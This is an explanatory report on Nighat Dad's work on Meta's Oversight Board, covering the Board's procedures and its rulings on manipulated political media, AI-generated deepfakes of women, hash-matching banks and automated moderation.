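# Nighat Dad on Meta's Oversight Board: content moderation, automation and AI-generated media

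## Nighat Dad's role and how the Oversight Board works

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer and digital rights activist who founded the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a non-profit that works on digital freedoms in Pakistan. She has been a member of Meta's Oversight Board since the company presented its first members in May 2020. The Board, which Meta funds through a trust, reviews the company's decisions about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It can order Meta to remove or restore a post, and it can advise Meta to change its rules. Two of its 2024 decisions deal with manipulated media, meaning video, audio or images that someone has altered or generated so that they may pass for authentic. One concerned an altered video of President Joe Biden, and the other concerned explicit AI images of two women in public life.

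Dad earned her law degree at the University of the Punjab. *Pakistani lawyer, digital rights activist, and member of Facebook’s Content Oversight Board* (2023), an interview with her by the AHA Foundation, a US women's rights group, traces DRF to her time in legal practice, when she saw many women facing harassment online and no law that dealt with it. She founded the women-led organisation in 2013. It runs a free helpline for victims of online harassment, the great majority of them women, which Dad describes as the first of its kind in the region. She has also campaigned for better laws on harassment and honour killings, and against the Pakistani government's attempts at censorship and surveillance. She had therefore argued for both more protection from abusive speech and less state control over speech before she joined the Board.

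Johnson (2020), a product lead at Facebook (now Meta), wrote in *A Privacy-Protected Way to Refer Cases to the Oversight Board* that the first 20 members joined in May 2020, after a year of consultation. NDTV listed Dad among them as an advocate who offered digital security training to women in Pakistan and across South Asia. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta chose the co-chairs, and Meta and the co-chairs together chose the remaining members. In April 2023 the Board announced that Meta was withdrawing from the selection process and that, after two pending appointments, the Board alone would choose new members. Members sign their contracts with the Board, and Meta cannot remove them. The trustees can remove members only for breaching the code of conduct, not for how they decided on a post.

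Board members serve three-year terms and may serve no more than three. The Board renewed 17 of the 2020 members for a second term in April 2023. Carozza and San Martín later reported in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that two of the founding co-chairs would stay on as ordinary members for their third and last terms. In April 2026, the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* page still listed Dad among 20 members. She joined with the first group in 2020, so the three-term limit would end her service in 2029.

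### From a user's report to a ruling

A case starts when someone reports a post and Meta leaves it up, or when Meta removes a post and its author objects. That person can ask Meta to review its decision, but Meta's systems close some reports and appeals that nobody has reviewed within a set time, a practice known as auto-closing. After its final decision, Meta issues a reference number if the post is eligible, and the person then has 15 days to appeal to the Board. The Board's bylaws also require the person to have an active Facebook or Instagram account (Oversight Board, 2025). In the appeal, they can explain why they think Meta was wrong and how the decision could affect other people.

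At first, only people whose posts Meta had removed could appeal to the Oversight Board. According to the Board's *How we do our work*, it began accepting appeals from users who wanted a post taken down in April 2021. That change matters for anyone who finds a sexual image of herself that Meta has left up on Instagram. The Board still cannot review private messages, WhatsApp, Marketplace listings or intellectual property disputes. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult, and can ask for a policy advisory opinion, which is non-binding general advice on a rule.

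The Board takes very few of the appeals it receives, and looks for cases that could guide later ones. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) describes the selection process. Staff filter the appeals into a longlist, and a committee of at least five members narrows it to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers then check the shortlist and may remove cases that the bylaws exclude, for instance where a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability. The committee chooses from the remaining cases, by majority vote if it cannot agree. Sometimes Meta admits a mistake at this point and reverses its decision. The committee may then send the case for a summary decision, a shorter procedure in which the panel votes but the full Board does not.

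Each standard case goes to a panel of five, which must include both men and women and at least one member from the region that the post mainly affects. Panelists are otherwise assigned at random, and the Board does not publish their names. Meta supplies the history of the case and its reasons for the decision, and the panel can ask the company further questions. Meta may decline to answer for reasons that include legal privilege, privacy and its own judgement that the Board does not reasonably need the information. It answered all eight questions in the Biden case and all 13 in the explicit images case.

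The Board invites public comments from any person or organisation. According to an early Oversight Board presentation, people had two weeks to submit them. The panel also receives research on law, language and political context, which staff carry out or commission.

The five panel members deliberate in private, and all must take part and vote. They try for consensus, but three votes are enough, and the written decision can include dissenting views. The draft then goes to every member of the Board for comment. A majority can approve it for publication or send the case to a new panel. Meta checks the text before publication to ensure that it does not expose anyone's personal data, but may not change the substance.

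The official timetable has grown longer. The early presentation allowed 90 days from Meta's final decision to the Board's ruling. Under the 2025 bylaws, the committee may take up to 90 days to select a case, and the Board then aims to decide within 90 days of announcing the selection, so an appeal can take about six months even on schedule. Meta can request an expedited procedure with a 30-day limit, and the co-chairs can choose it with Meta's consent, but the user who appealed has no right to it.

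An Oversight Board ruling has two parts, a decision on the post and recommendations on Meta's rules or enforcement. The decision on whether the post stays up or comes down is binding, and Meta must carry it out within seven days unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and act on them if it has the technical and operational capacity, which the bylaws leave the company to judge. Meta may refuse the recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The decision matters most to the individual user, while the recommendations usually matter more to everyone else because they concern the Community Standards, Meta's published rules on what people may post.

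### The human rights test

The Board asks first whether a post broke Meta's own rules, and it weighs the values that Meta says those rules serve. It then asks whether removing the post, or leaving it up, fits Meta's human rights responsibilities. For this it borrows a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. A restriction on speech must meet three conditions:

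- **Legality.** The rule must be public and clear enough for people to know in advance what they may not post.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve a purpose that the treaty recognises, such as protecting the rights of others.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be able to achieve that purpose, and must be the least intrusive measure that would do so.

The treaty binds states, not companies such as Meta. But in 2021 Meta reaffirmed its commitment to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework. As the Board explained in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), it uses the three conditions to interpret that commitment when it reviews Meta's rules. The conditions therefore have authority over Meta only because of the company's own undertaking. The Board also accepts that a company may sometimes remove speech that a government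 could not ban.

In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), for example, the Oversight Board found that Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" was unclear to most users, partly because "photoshop" suggests editing by hand while much of this material now comes from generative AI. The Board considered the rule's aim legitimate because it protected the privacy and health of the people in the images and their freedom from discrimination. It found removal necessary because the harm came from people sharing and seeing the images, and a label would only have told viewers that they were false. The unclear wording did not prevent removal, because the Board thought that the two users in this case, at least, should have understood the rule.

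### What Dad hoped for in 2020

TechAfrica News (2020) carried the announcement of the first members on 7 May 2020. Four days later, Dad published an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. She described the Board as one of several experiments in making private companies more accountable, alongside competition law and demands for transparency. She argued that it should be taken seriously because it was independent. Its members did not work for Facebook, and the company would have to carry out their rulings. She hoped the Board might in time become a model for other social media companies, though she also expressed reservations.

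Dad was most concerned about people in the Global South and women. She wrote that people in the Global South, and not only the North, should have their views "heard, considered and respected", and she tied this hope to a plan for the Board to grow to 40 members. She also wanted the Board to consider structural inequality when it judged speech, because Facebook had drawn criticism over the safety of women on its platforms.

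That growth did not happen. In 2023 the Board settled on 26 members as the best number for timely decisions, and by April 2026 it had 20. The rules give the Global South some representation because the membership must cover seven world regions and every panel must include someone from the region concerned, but that person has only one of the five votes. Public participation varies with the subject of the case. In the Biden case, 35 of the 49 public comments came from the United States and Canada and two came from Central and South Asia. In the explicit images case, which concerned an Indian woman and an American woman, 24 of the 88 comments came from Central and South Asia. The rules on panel membership cannot ensure that the Board chooses enough cases that concern the region.

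### Speech, safety and gender

In an AHA Foundation interview on 28 February 2023, after more than two years of casework, Dad argued that free speech is a feminist issue because restrictions on it often hurt women first. She said that authorities policing "morality" block material on reproductive health, which women need most, and that men accused of harassment can use criminal defamation laws against the women who speak out. She also described the abuse that drives women politicians, activists and journalists in Pakistan off social media, and said that women outside public life face it too.

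Dad therefore sees safety and free expression as compatible. "I don't see this as a binary choice", she said, explaining that people need safety to speak without fear. This is a persuasive description of a healthy platform, but it does not decide individual cases, in which the Board must still either leave a post up or take it down. Dad acknowledged this when she called the balance challenging. She named local context, the intent behind a post and its capacity to cause immediate real-world harm as guides for striking that balance. She also thought Western countries could learn from the damage done by hate speech in places such as Myanmar, and from dissidents and minorities elsewhere whose experience shows how badly people need free expression.

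Gender was one of seven strategic priorities that the Board announced in October 2022, and Dad said that she was leading the work on it. She said the work had already had a significant impact, and gave the example of a case about the harassment of minority women in India. The Board had to weigh the risk of spreading hatred against the value of making the abuse known, and it then called on Meta to review its policies. The case shows that the Board was taking up the subject, but a call for a review is only a recommendation, and Dad did not point to a rule that Meta had changed as a result. She was surest of the Board's progress in getting Meta to be more open about how it works.

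### Whose view a decision expresses

The Board's later decisions on women's safety cannot be read as Dad's own, despite her lead on gender, because of how the Board works. According to a note at the end of the Biden decision, panels of five prepare decisions, a majority of the Board approves them, and they do not necessarily represent the personal views of all members. A minority in that case wanted the video removed, but the decision does not name them. Members also agree to keep deliberations confidential and to speak about decisions only through joint statements.

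Dad's signed writing and interviews are evidence of her views, while a decision is evidence of what the Board's majority would approve. DRF submitted a public comment in each of the two 2024 cases, and the Board cited both. Although Dad founded DRF and sits on the Board, these comments are evidence only of DRF's views. Panelists must declare conflicts of interest, and neither decision mentions whether Dad declared one.

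No public record shows what part she played in either case, including whether or how she voted. As a member, she was entitled to read and comment on both drafts, whether or not she sat on a panel. The requirement for a panelist from the affected region does not establish that she sat on the explicit images panel, because Sudhir Krishnaswamy, an Indian law professor, could also have met it.

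## Altered political media: when to label and when to remove

### The looped video of Biden

In October 2022, President Joe Biden voted in the US midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, who was voting for the first time. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. Biden placed hers above her chest, where she had told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted seven seconds of this footage, edited to loop the moment of contact so that Biden seemed to be touching her inappropriately. The caption called him a "sick pedophile". The clip is a cheap fake, made with ordinary editing, rather than a deepfake, which uses AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

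Other posts with the same looped video had gone viral in January 2023, but according to the Oversight Board this one had fewer than 30 views and no shares. Another user reported it as hate speech, and Meta's systems closed the report without review. The user appealed, and when a human reviewer left the post up, took the case to the Board. Fact-checkers working with Meta had already rated many of the viral posts, but they had rated each post as a whole, including its caption, so Meta's matching software did not apply those ratings to a post that paired the same video with different words.

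Meta's 2020 manipulated media rule allowed it to remove a video only if AI had produced or altered it, if an average person would not notice the editing, and if it showed someone saying words they had not said. The maker of the Biden clip had not used AI, most Board members thought anyone could see the looping, and the clip showed an act rather than invented words. The Board therefore upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up on 5 February 2024. The majority also accepted the caption, because Meta's bullying rule exempts criminal allegations against adults, even contemptuous ones.

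A minority wanted the post removed. They thought the clip could still mislead an average user, and the caption became a malicious personal attack once its author backed it with false evidence. In their view, a false video that people might take as proof of a serious crime is not protected speech. They considered it defamatory and directly harmful to elections, and thought only removal would prevent the harm. This argument is stronger for the viral copies than for a post that about 30 people saw, 18 months before the next presidential election.

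### What the Board asked Meta to change

Although Meta had applied its rule correctly, the Oversight Board called it incoherent because the rule's limits had little to do with harm. Meta said the rule covered only speech because, in 2020, videos of people speaking seemed the most misleading and the easiest to detect. The Board doubted that this was still true. It saw no reason to exclude audio, which gives listeners fewer clues that something is wrong. It also objected to limiting the rule to AI, since ordinary editing was more common and could be just as misleading. Michael McConnell, then a co-chair, said in a Board statement that the lack of any rule on fake audio was perhaps the most worrying gap, because such fakes were among the most potent forms of electoral disinformation.

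The Board first recommended that Meta close these gaps by covering audio as well as video, and actions as well as words, whatever the method of editing. It also asked Meta to publish a single rule and define the harms it should prevent. Meta had published the rule in two places with different wording. One version, apparently by mistake, applied to videos that would make viewers think they were watching AI-generated content, which is the reverse of what Meta meant. Neither version named a harm beyond misleading people, which does not by itself justify restricting speech under the human rights test, although protecting the right to vote does.

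The Board's remaining recommendation was that Meta stop removing manipulated media when a post broke no other rule, and label it instead. Meta would attach the label to the video or audio itself and to every identical copy. The Board thought that removal could feed suspicions of bias and cover-up, whereas with a label Meta could tell viewers that someone had altered the media without taking a position on the underlying claim. Labeling would not depend on fact-checkers, whose numbers vary greatly between languages. Meta could still remove false information about how or when to vote, because another rule already prohibited it.

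The Board left photographs out, although in principle it wanted the same rule for all media. Photographs would add much more material, and if Meta labelled only a small part of it, people might assume that every unlabelled picture was genuine. Meta had also given the Board evidence, in an earlier case on COVID-19 misinformation, that labels lose their effect over time, possibly because people see too many of them. The Board encouraged Meta to study manipulated photographs and include them later if it could enforce the rule consistently.

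The public comments were divided. CyberScoop reported that Adam Schiff, then a member of the US House of Representatives, thought leaving the video up would encourage others to use cheap fakes in the 2024 election. David Inserra and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that extending the rule to videos edited without AI could seriously harm political and other expression. Labelling meets part of their objection because the speech stays up, but Meta must still decide which edits are significant enough to label.

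The Oversight Board cited DRF's comment (PC-18035) and two others when it discussed how manipulated media can weaken public trust in online information and so interfere with political processes. The Board did not say whether DRF preferred labels or removal. In this case, the Board put harm ahead of editing technique. Dad similarly gave weight to real-world harm in her 2023 interview.

### Meta's reply and the new labels

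In its formal reply to the Oversight Board on 5 April 2024, Meta marked all three recommendations as "implementing in full". It promised to start adding "Made with AI" labels to video, audio and images in May, and to stop removing media solely under the old rule in July. Meta had begun reviewing that rule in spring 2023, before the Board's decision, so the Board was not the only cause of the change. The review included consultations in 34 countries and a survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% of whom favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say.

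In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed Meta's reply and promised to monitor what the company did. The reply was less complete than Meta's wording suggests. The "Made with AI" label depended on signs of AI or disclosure by the person posting, so it would have missed the Biden loop. Meta also added a more prominent label for any digitally altered media, but only where it saw a "particularly high risk" of materially deceiving the public on an important matter. A copy of the loop with 30 views would probably not have qualified. Meta also defined the harm as deception, although the Board had asked it to name other harms.

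Meta later renamed the ordinary label "AI Info". By 2025 it had three labels, which the Oversight Board, in *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, described in detail:

| Label | When it applies | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Meta detects standard AI markers in a still image, or the person posting discloses the use of AI | Automatically for still images; only through disclosure for video and audio |
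| High Risk | Digitally created or altered media that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter | Meta's policy teams decide after human review |
| High Risk AI | The same conditions, with reliable signs of AI | Meta's policy teams decide after human review |

None of these labels makes Meta show a post to fewer people. Users who try to reshare a post with a High Risk label may see a warning first.

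The Board had asked for broader coverage of video and audio and had advised caution about photographs, but Meta's automatic detection covered only still images. The Board's concern that partial labelling would make unlabelled material look trustworthy therefore applied to video and audio.

In February 2025, Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reported that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw the AI Info label on more than 360 million items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. Facebook users saw labels more than 380 billion times and clicked on or otherwise responded to them about 26 million times, roughly once per 15,000 views. People can read a label without clicking on it, so the low rate does not prove that they ignored it. The Board had wanted a count for the first 90 days after the May launch, a period that ended before October. The figures also do not show how much deceptive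 media went unlabeled or how often Meta used its High Risk labels.

### The Kurdish audio clip

Less than two weeks before the October 2024 parliamentary elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, a media outlet affiliated with the Kurdistan Democratic Party posted a two-minute recording on Facebook. The caption described it as a conversation in which Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers from the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan, planned to rig the vote. The outlet's page had about four million followers, and the post drew about 200,000 views. Two users reported it, and Meta closed both reports without review. When one of them appealed, Meta relied on an automated classifier's score and left the post unlabelled.

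Meanwhile Meta had found three other posts with the same audio and a combined total of more than 1.5 million views. It consulted a news organisation and one of its Trusted Partners, outside groups that advise it on content. They pointed to stilted speech, disjointed background sound and the results of AI detection tools. Meta put a High Risk label on those three posts but not on the outlet's. It told the Oversight Board that labelling every copy could confuse users, since some posts might be debunking or condemning the recording.

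The Board rejected this explanation and ordered Meta to label the post, in a ruling that The National (2025) covered that June. The Board called the failure to label all copies "incoherent and unjustifiable" and found that it contradicted Meta's commitment after the Biden case. Meta's concern about debunking posts is reasonable for a label that rates a whole post as false, but much weaker here, because the High Risk label states only that the content "may have been digitally created or altered", which is equally true when someone posts the audio to expose it.

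The Oversight Board recommended that Meta label all content containing the same manipulated media, and that it show labels in the language each user has chosen. Facebook was available in Sorani Kurdish but the labels were not, so voters who used it in Sorani could hear the accusation with subtitles in their own language, but could not read the warning on labelled copies in that language. Meta also had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers during the election. In 2020, Dad had hoped that complaints from the Global South would get the kind of hearing this one received.

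### The Haifa video and provenance metadata

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings on a Facebook page posing as a news source, with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The video had more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but no human reviewed it. Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar TikTok video as an AI fake. Meta's classifier sent the post to fact-checkers, but they never got to it.

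In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Oversight Board ruled on 10 March 2026 that Meta should have applied a High Risk AI label to the video. It did not require removal, because it thought the video unlikely to cause imminent violence. After the Board took up the case, Meta said it had left the post up because no outside partner had warned it of a risk of physical harm, and that too much time had passed to add a label. The post was removed before the ruling, after questions from the Board led Meta to investigate the page's administrators. Meta disabled three accounts under its rules against deceptive behaviour, which took down the page and everything on it without Meta having to judge the video.

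The case also showed the limits of relying on people to disclose AI, since someone who runs a fake news page will not do so. The Board therefore put more weight on provenance metadata, which is data in a file that records how someone made or edited it. An industry coalition known as C2PA sets the technical standard. Tools that follow the standard write this record when they create an image or video, and later edits can add to it. A platform that receives the file can read the record and show users a summary, called Content Credentials.

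This process can fail at several points. Some AI tools attach no metadata, and users can easily strip it from a file before posting. Meta's systems automatically read it only in still images. The Oversight Board was also concerned by research showing that only some of the images and videos from Meta's own AI tools carried Content Credentials and received proper labels, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Metadata can support a label, but a video without it is not necessarily authentic.

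The Board made seven recommendations. It asked Meta to:

- create a Community Standard for AI-generated content, separate from its misinformation rules;
- attach Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its own AI tools produce;
- show Content Credentials to users whenever they exist;
- invest in better detection of AI audio, video and images;
- apply High Risk labels much more often, and report the quarterly totals for 2026;
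- explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI;
- look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for outside partners to raise the alarm.

The Board's reasoning for a separate AI standard was that much AI content deceives nobody, so rules on showing where media came from should not be mixed with rules against deception. This is compatible with the Biden decision, even though the Board told Meta in that case to disregard the method of editing, as long as the misinformation rules still cover cheap fakes. An AI standard alone would not cover another looped video.

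Meta replied on 8 May 2026 and declined to create the separate standard. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, called this "a missed opportunity for structural clarity". According to Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Meta considered that its existing crisis procedures already met one recommendation and that it had partly implemented three others, on credentials, watermarks and detection. It was still assessing whether it could apply High Risk labels more often and explain its penalties. Mansour was wary of that answer because some earlier recommendations had remained under assessment for more than two years.

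### The September 2026 removals

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes of women. The first, which a Facebook user posted in November 2025, showed a Labour Party councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The councillor and another person reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed the reports or the appeals that followed. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, Meta later argued that the video needed no label because it was satirical, had little engagement and did not appear during an election or crisis.

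In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a majority of the Oversight Board found that the video broke Meta's rule on hateful conduct because it attributed serious sexual crime to refugees as a group. Meta had read the words as a claim about only some refugees. A minority of the Board thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions and was political speech, which deserved a higher threshold for removal. If the video had not been hateful, most members would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. Some thought even this too restrictive and preferred the ordinary AI Info label. Others would have removed the video, given the seriousness of the harm and how rarely Meta applies labels in practice.

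The other video was of a young Muslim woman who had spoken on the news as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. She was then abused online about her appearance, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*. The altered video showed her claiming to have a new official health post and giving diet advice while eating junk food. Meta explained in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) that its bullying rule protects private adults from some "unwanted manipulated imagery", but not from footage that misrepresents their conduct. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up, and Meta agreed to comply within seven days.

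According to Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases, and Meta had 60 days to respond. In the councillor case, the Board asked Meta to use High Risk labels in more situations, limit the spread of deceptive AI content, penalise repeat offenders more heavily and publish more data on its labels. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, reported that the Board also wanted Meta to prioritise AI content that users report. Pamela San Martín, a co-chair of the Board, said that people increasingly use deepfakes to harass women and silence them in public debate. Dad had described online abuse silencing women in Pakistan too.

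### Whether the Board has moved away from labels

The councillor ruling is consistent with the preference for labels that the Board expressed in 2024. That recommendation applied only to media that broke no other rule, and the majority removed this video as hate speech. The majority still favoured a label for deception alone. The campaigner's video also raised a different problem, since both the Board's description of the case and Meta's defence concerned harassment. As with the explicit AI images, a label would do little against ridicule, which can hurt someone even when every viewer knows the video is fake.

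However, the Board has become less confident that labels are enough. In 2024 it criticised Meta for not telling users, or letting them appeal, when it reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false or altered. In the Haifa case some members wanted every High Risk AI label to come with reduced reach, and by September 2026 the majority was asking for more measures against the spread of deceptive AI content. The case for labels over removal assumes that a label can prevent the harm, but Meta gave the Board good reason to doubt this by not labelling the Haifa video or the councillor's, and by labelling only some copies of the Kurdish audio.

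Part of the problem is the threshold for labeling. In another case, about an AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, the European fact-checking network EFCSN (2026) argued that Meta should label media whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. A lower threshold would help local politicians, because fakes of them rarely reach a national audience. It would also mean many more labels, and the Board warned in 2024 that people may stop noticing them.

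The distinction between deception and hate speech affects people like the councillor. If the fake had shown her taking an invented position on housing, most of the Board would have left it on Facebook with a label, even though she had reported it herself.

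## Sexualized AI images and the failures of automated moderation

On 25 July 2024, the Oversight Board ruled on two explicit AI images together. One resembled a public figure from India, and Meta had left it on Instagram. The other resembled an American public figure, and Meta had removed it from Facebook. When the Board announced the cases, co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt said that Meta moderates some markets and languages faster and better than others. Williams (2024) reported in *Meta Oversight Board Announces Plans to Rule on Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* that the Board paired the two countries to see whether Meta was protecting women fairly everywhere. The Board did not name either woman, to avoid exposing them to more harassment.

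### The two images

An Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women posted the first picture, which showed a nude woman from behind with her face visible. The post also included a similar picture of her in beachwear, which was probably the source. A user reported the post as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's systems closed it. The user appealed, and the systems closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case, and later disabled the account.

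The second image showed a nude woman being groped. A user posted it in a Facebook group for AI creations, with the famous woman's name in the caption. Someone else had already posted an identical image, which Meta's policy specialists had removed as "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and added to a matching bank. Meta's systems recognised the new copy and removed it automatically. The user appealed, saying they had meant to entertain people, but Meta's systems closed the appeal without a review, as they had done with the appeal to take down the first image.

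### Matching banks and press reports

To add an image to a matching bank, Meta converts it into a string of data, called a hash, that identifies the image. Each bank is tied to a particular Community Standard. When someone posts an image that matches a stored hash, Meta's systems apply that bank's action, such as removal. Meta can therefore remove many copies after one human decision, without anyone reporting them.

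Automated matching also repeats reviewers' mistakes across the platform. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper published in September 2024, describes how a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that Meta's systems remove automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. Meta told the Board that its internal teams must generally approve each addition to the bank.

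The problem was how Meta chose which images to bank. It banked the American image because media reports indicated that it was circulating. It found no such reports about the Indian image, and banked it only after the Oversight Board asked why it had not done so. Press coverage is a poor guide to how much harm an image does, and it is useless for most women because newspapers rarely report on fakes of people who are not famous. These women must search for and report each copy themselves, or put up with it.

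Even with better choices about what to bank, anyone could still generate a new image that no bank contains. In its public comment on the case (PC-27072), DRF pointed out that matching banks are "restricted by the database of known images". The Board agreed that this limits their use against AI images and called the banks only one tool among several. The banks can still stop reposting, which is a large part of the problem according to the RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims of sexual violence. The foundation told the Board that it saw many copies of the same video.

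RATI also described offenders who post a video jointly from two accounts and keep using the second after Meta penalises the first. Meta gave no strikes, or penalty points, to accounts that posted copies of the American image detected by its bank. The Board asked Meta to reconsider this, but accepted that strikes could punish people who did not know an image was fake or non-consensual.

### Closing reports that nobody has read

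Meta told the Board that, except for reports of child sexual abuse material, its systems may close a report that nobody has reviewed within 48 hours if the technology has not detected a high likelihood of a violation. This makes sense for clearing weak reports from a long queue, but it works worst for posts that the technology misjudges, where user reports are most valuable.

The Indian image, for example, did not break Meta's nudity rule, which prohibited close-ups of nude buttocks, because the company did not consider it a close-up. To find the violation, a reviewer had to recognise the image as a sexualized fake of a real woman. No person reviewed it, although the account name and hashtags would have made this easy for a person to see.

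Auto-closing had kept the Indian image online, and many public comments criticised its use in cases of sexual abuse. The American Sunlight Project warned that a fake of a woman politician could gain hundreds of thousands of views and, in some countries, endanger her life. The Board thought that even a 48-hour wait could be harmful, and considered whether Meta should exempt such reports from auto-closing. It was cautious and made no recommendation, because it lacked information about how Meta used the practice under its other rules, but it asked for careful risk assessment.

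### Why the Board chose removal

Unlike in the Biden case, the Board rejected a label, because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the images. The hashtags on one post and the Facebook group that hosted the other already indicated that the images were AI-generated, so a label would have added little information.

The Board then made four recommendations about Meta's written rules. It wanted Meta to move the ban on sexualized fakes from the rules on bullying to those on adult sexual exploitation, because people also post such images to build an audience, make money or send users to pornographic sites. The ban's existing location confused even specialists such as RATI, which regularly reported AI sexual images for victims but had never heard of the ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". Two more recommendations would have replaced "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop"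 with a broader term.

Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery required some sign of a lack of consent, such as a vengeful caption, a police record, a press report or a complaint from the person shown. In its last recommendation, the Board asked Meta to count evidence of AI generation or manipulation as another sign. It also asked Meta to drop, for these images, the condition that they be "non-commercial or produced in a private setting", which makes little sense when nobody photographed the scene.

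The Board considered a much broader change, under which Meta would presume that all intimate imagery is non-consensual unless it had evidence otherwise. It rejected this because Meta would remove too many permitted images and Meta's automated tools could not apply such a presumption. Adults often willingly share intimate photographs of themselves, and the Board had earlier criticised Meta for removing images about breast cancer. Sexualized fakes are different because Meta's bullying rule already treated them as unwanted. The Board accepted that its narrower proposal might still lead Meta to remove an occasional AI image made with consent.

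### Meta's answer to the four recommendations

Meta replied to the Oversight Board's four recommendations on 26 September 2024, in *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024), and fully accepted only the change to the term "photoshop". In June 2026, the Board reviewed progress on all four in its decision on a related case, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, and concluded that Meta had not meaningfully implemented them.

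| Recommendation | Meta's reply in 2024 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the ban to the rules on adult sexual exploitation | Assessing feasibility | Meta considered it implemented; the Board considered it "reframed" |
| Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" | Assessing feasibility | Meta did not expect to make the change |
| Replace "photoshop" with a broader term | Implementing in full | Meta was still updating the wording |
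| Treat AI generation or manipulation as a sign of non-consent | Assessing feasibility | Meta's rule covered AI images but still required another sign |

Explaining its reluctance, Meta argued that some sexualized political commentary degrades its target without exploiting anyone, and that the heavier penalties for sexual exploitation could be excessive in those cases. It also thought that the word "non-consensual" might weaken the bullying rule, which requires no evidence about consent. That is a fair drafting concern, but Meta could address it by stating in the rule that it presumes sexualized fakes to be non-consensual. On the last recommendation, Meta wanted to let people use AI to make images of themselves as art or entertainment.

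In October 2025, Meta extended its rule on intimate imagery to AI-generated images. In November 2026, Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy still did not list AI generation as a sign of non-consent. It also required an image to be "non-commercial and produced in a private setting", whereas the 2024 version used "or". Read literally, the rule is now harder to satisfy on this point than it was before the Board asked Meta to relax it, and it may not cover a fake image that shows a woman in a public setting.

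### The Board's advice on automation

The September 2024 paper extended these concerns to automated moderation in general. A working group of unnamed Board members wrote it, so it is not evidence of Dad's own views. It advised companies to consult experts in human rights, free expression and ethics early in the design of moderation tools, and to build in the safeguards they recommend. It also repeated that platforms should treat AI manipulation in intimate images as a sign of non-consent.

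The paper also warned against judging a model by its results in English, or by averages that give English too much weight. A model that learned Amharic mainly from machine-translated English, for example, may miss humour or cultural meaning in the language, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia. The Board wanted companies to keep testing how well their systems work for the users most at risk.

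The Board argued that companies should tell users why their post was removed and whether a person or a machine made the decision. It also argued that users should be able to explain the context when they appeal, and that outside researchers should have access to data on how the systems perform. At the Board's request, Meta had already let users add context to their appeals. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of those users chose to add context. A third said they had been joking, and a fifth said they were raising awareness. The figures don't show how often Meta reversed a removal because of the added context.

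The case for human review is that automated systems remove harmless posts and miss harmful ones. A classifier once removed a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post even though the words "breast cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta improved its detection after the Board's advice, and over 30 days in 2023 the change sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that its systems would previously have removed. In another case, the systems left up a Polish post that used coded language to urge transgender people towards suicide.

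Adjusting the classifier alone cannot fix both missed violations and wrongful removals. When the Israel-Gaza war began in 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its systems needed to remove a post. The systems caught more violations but also removed much legitimate material, including footage from Al-Shifa Hospital. No human reviewed that removal or the appeal. The Board accepted that Meta needs automation at its scale, but asked for enough human review to support it, without saying how much.

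### Dad on deepfakes in Pakistan

Dad has described the danger of sexualized fakes more directly than the Board. In 2024, as Williams reported, she told Rolling Stone that blackmail with AI images and other online abuse had already led to honour killings and suicides in some parts of the world. The Oversight Board cited a similar case from the Kohistan region of Pakistan, where a father and uncle reportedly shot an 18-year-old woman after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral.

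An image can put a woman in danger even if it isn't explicit. *Deepfakes weaponised to target Pakistan's women leaders* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, described a fake video of Meena Majeed, a regional lawmaker, hugging the male chief minister of Balochistan. Another video put the face of Azma Bokhari, Punjab's information minister, on the sexualized body of an Indian actor. Bokhari went to the Lahore High Court to try to hold the people who spread it accountable.

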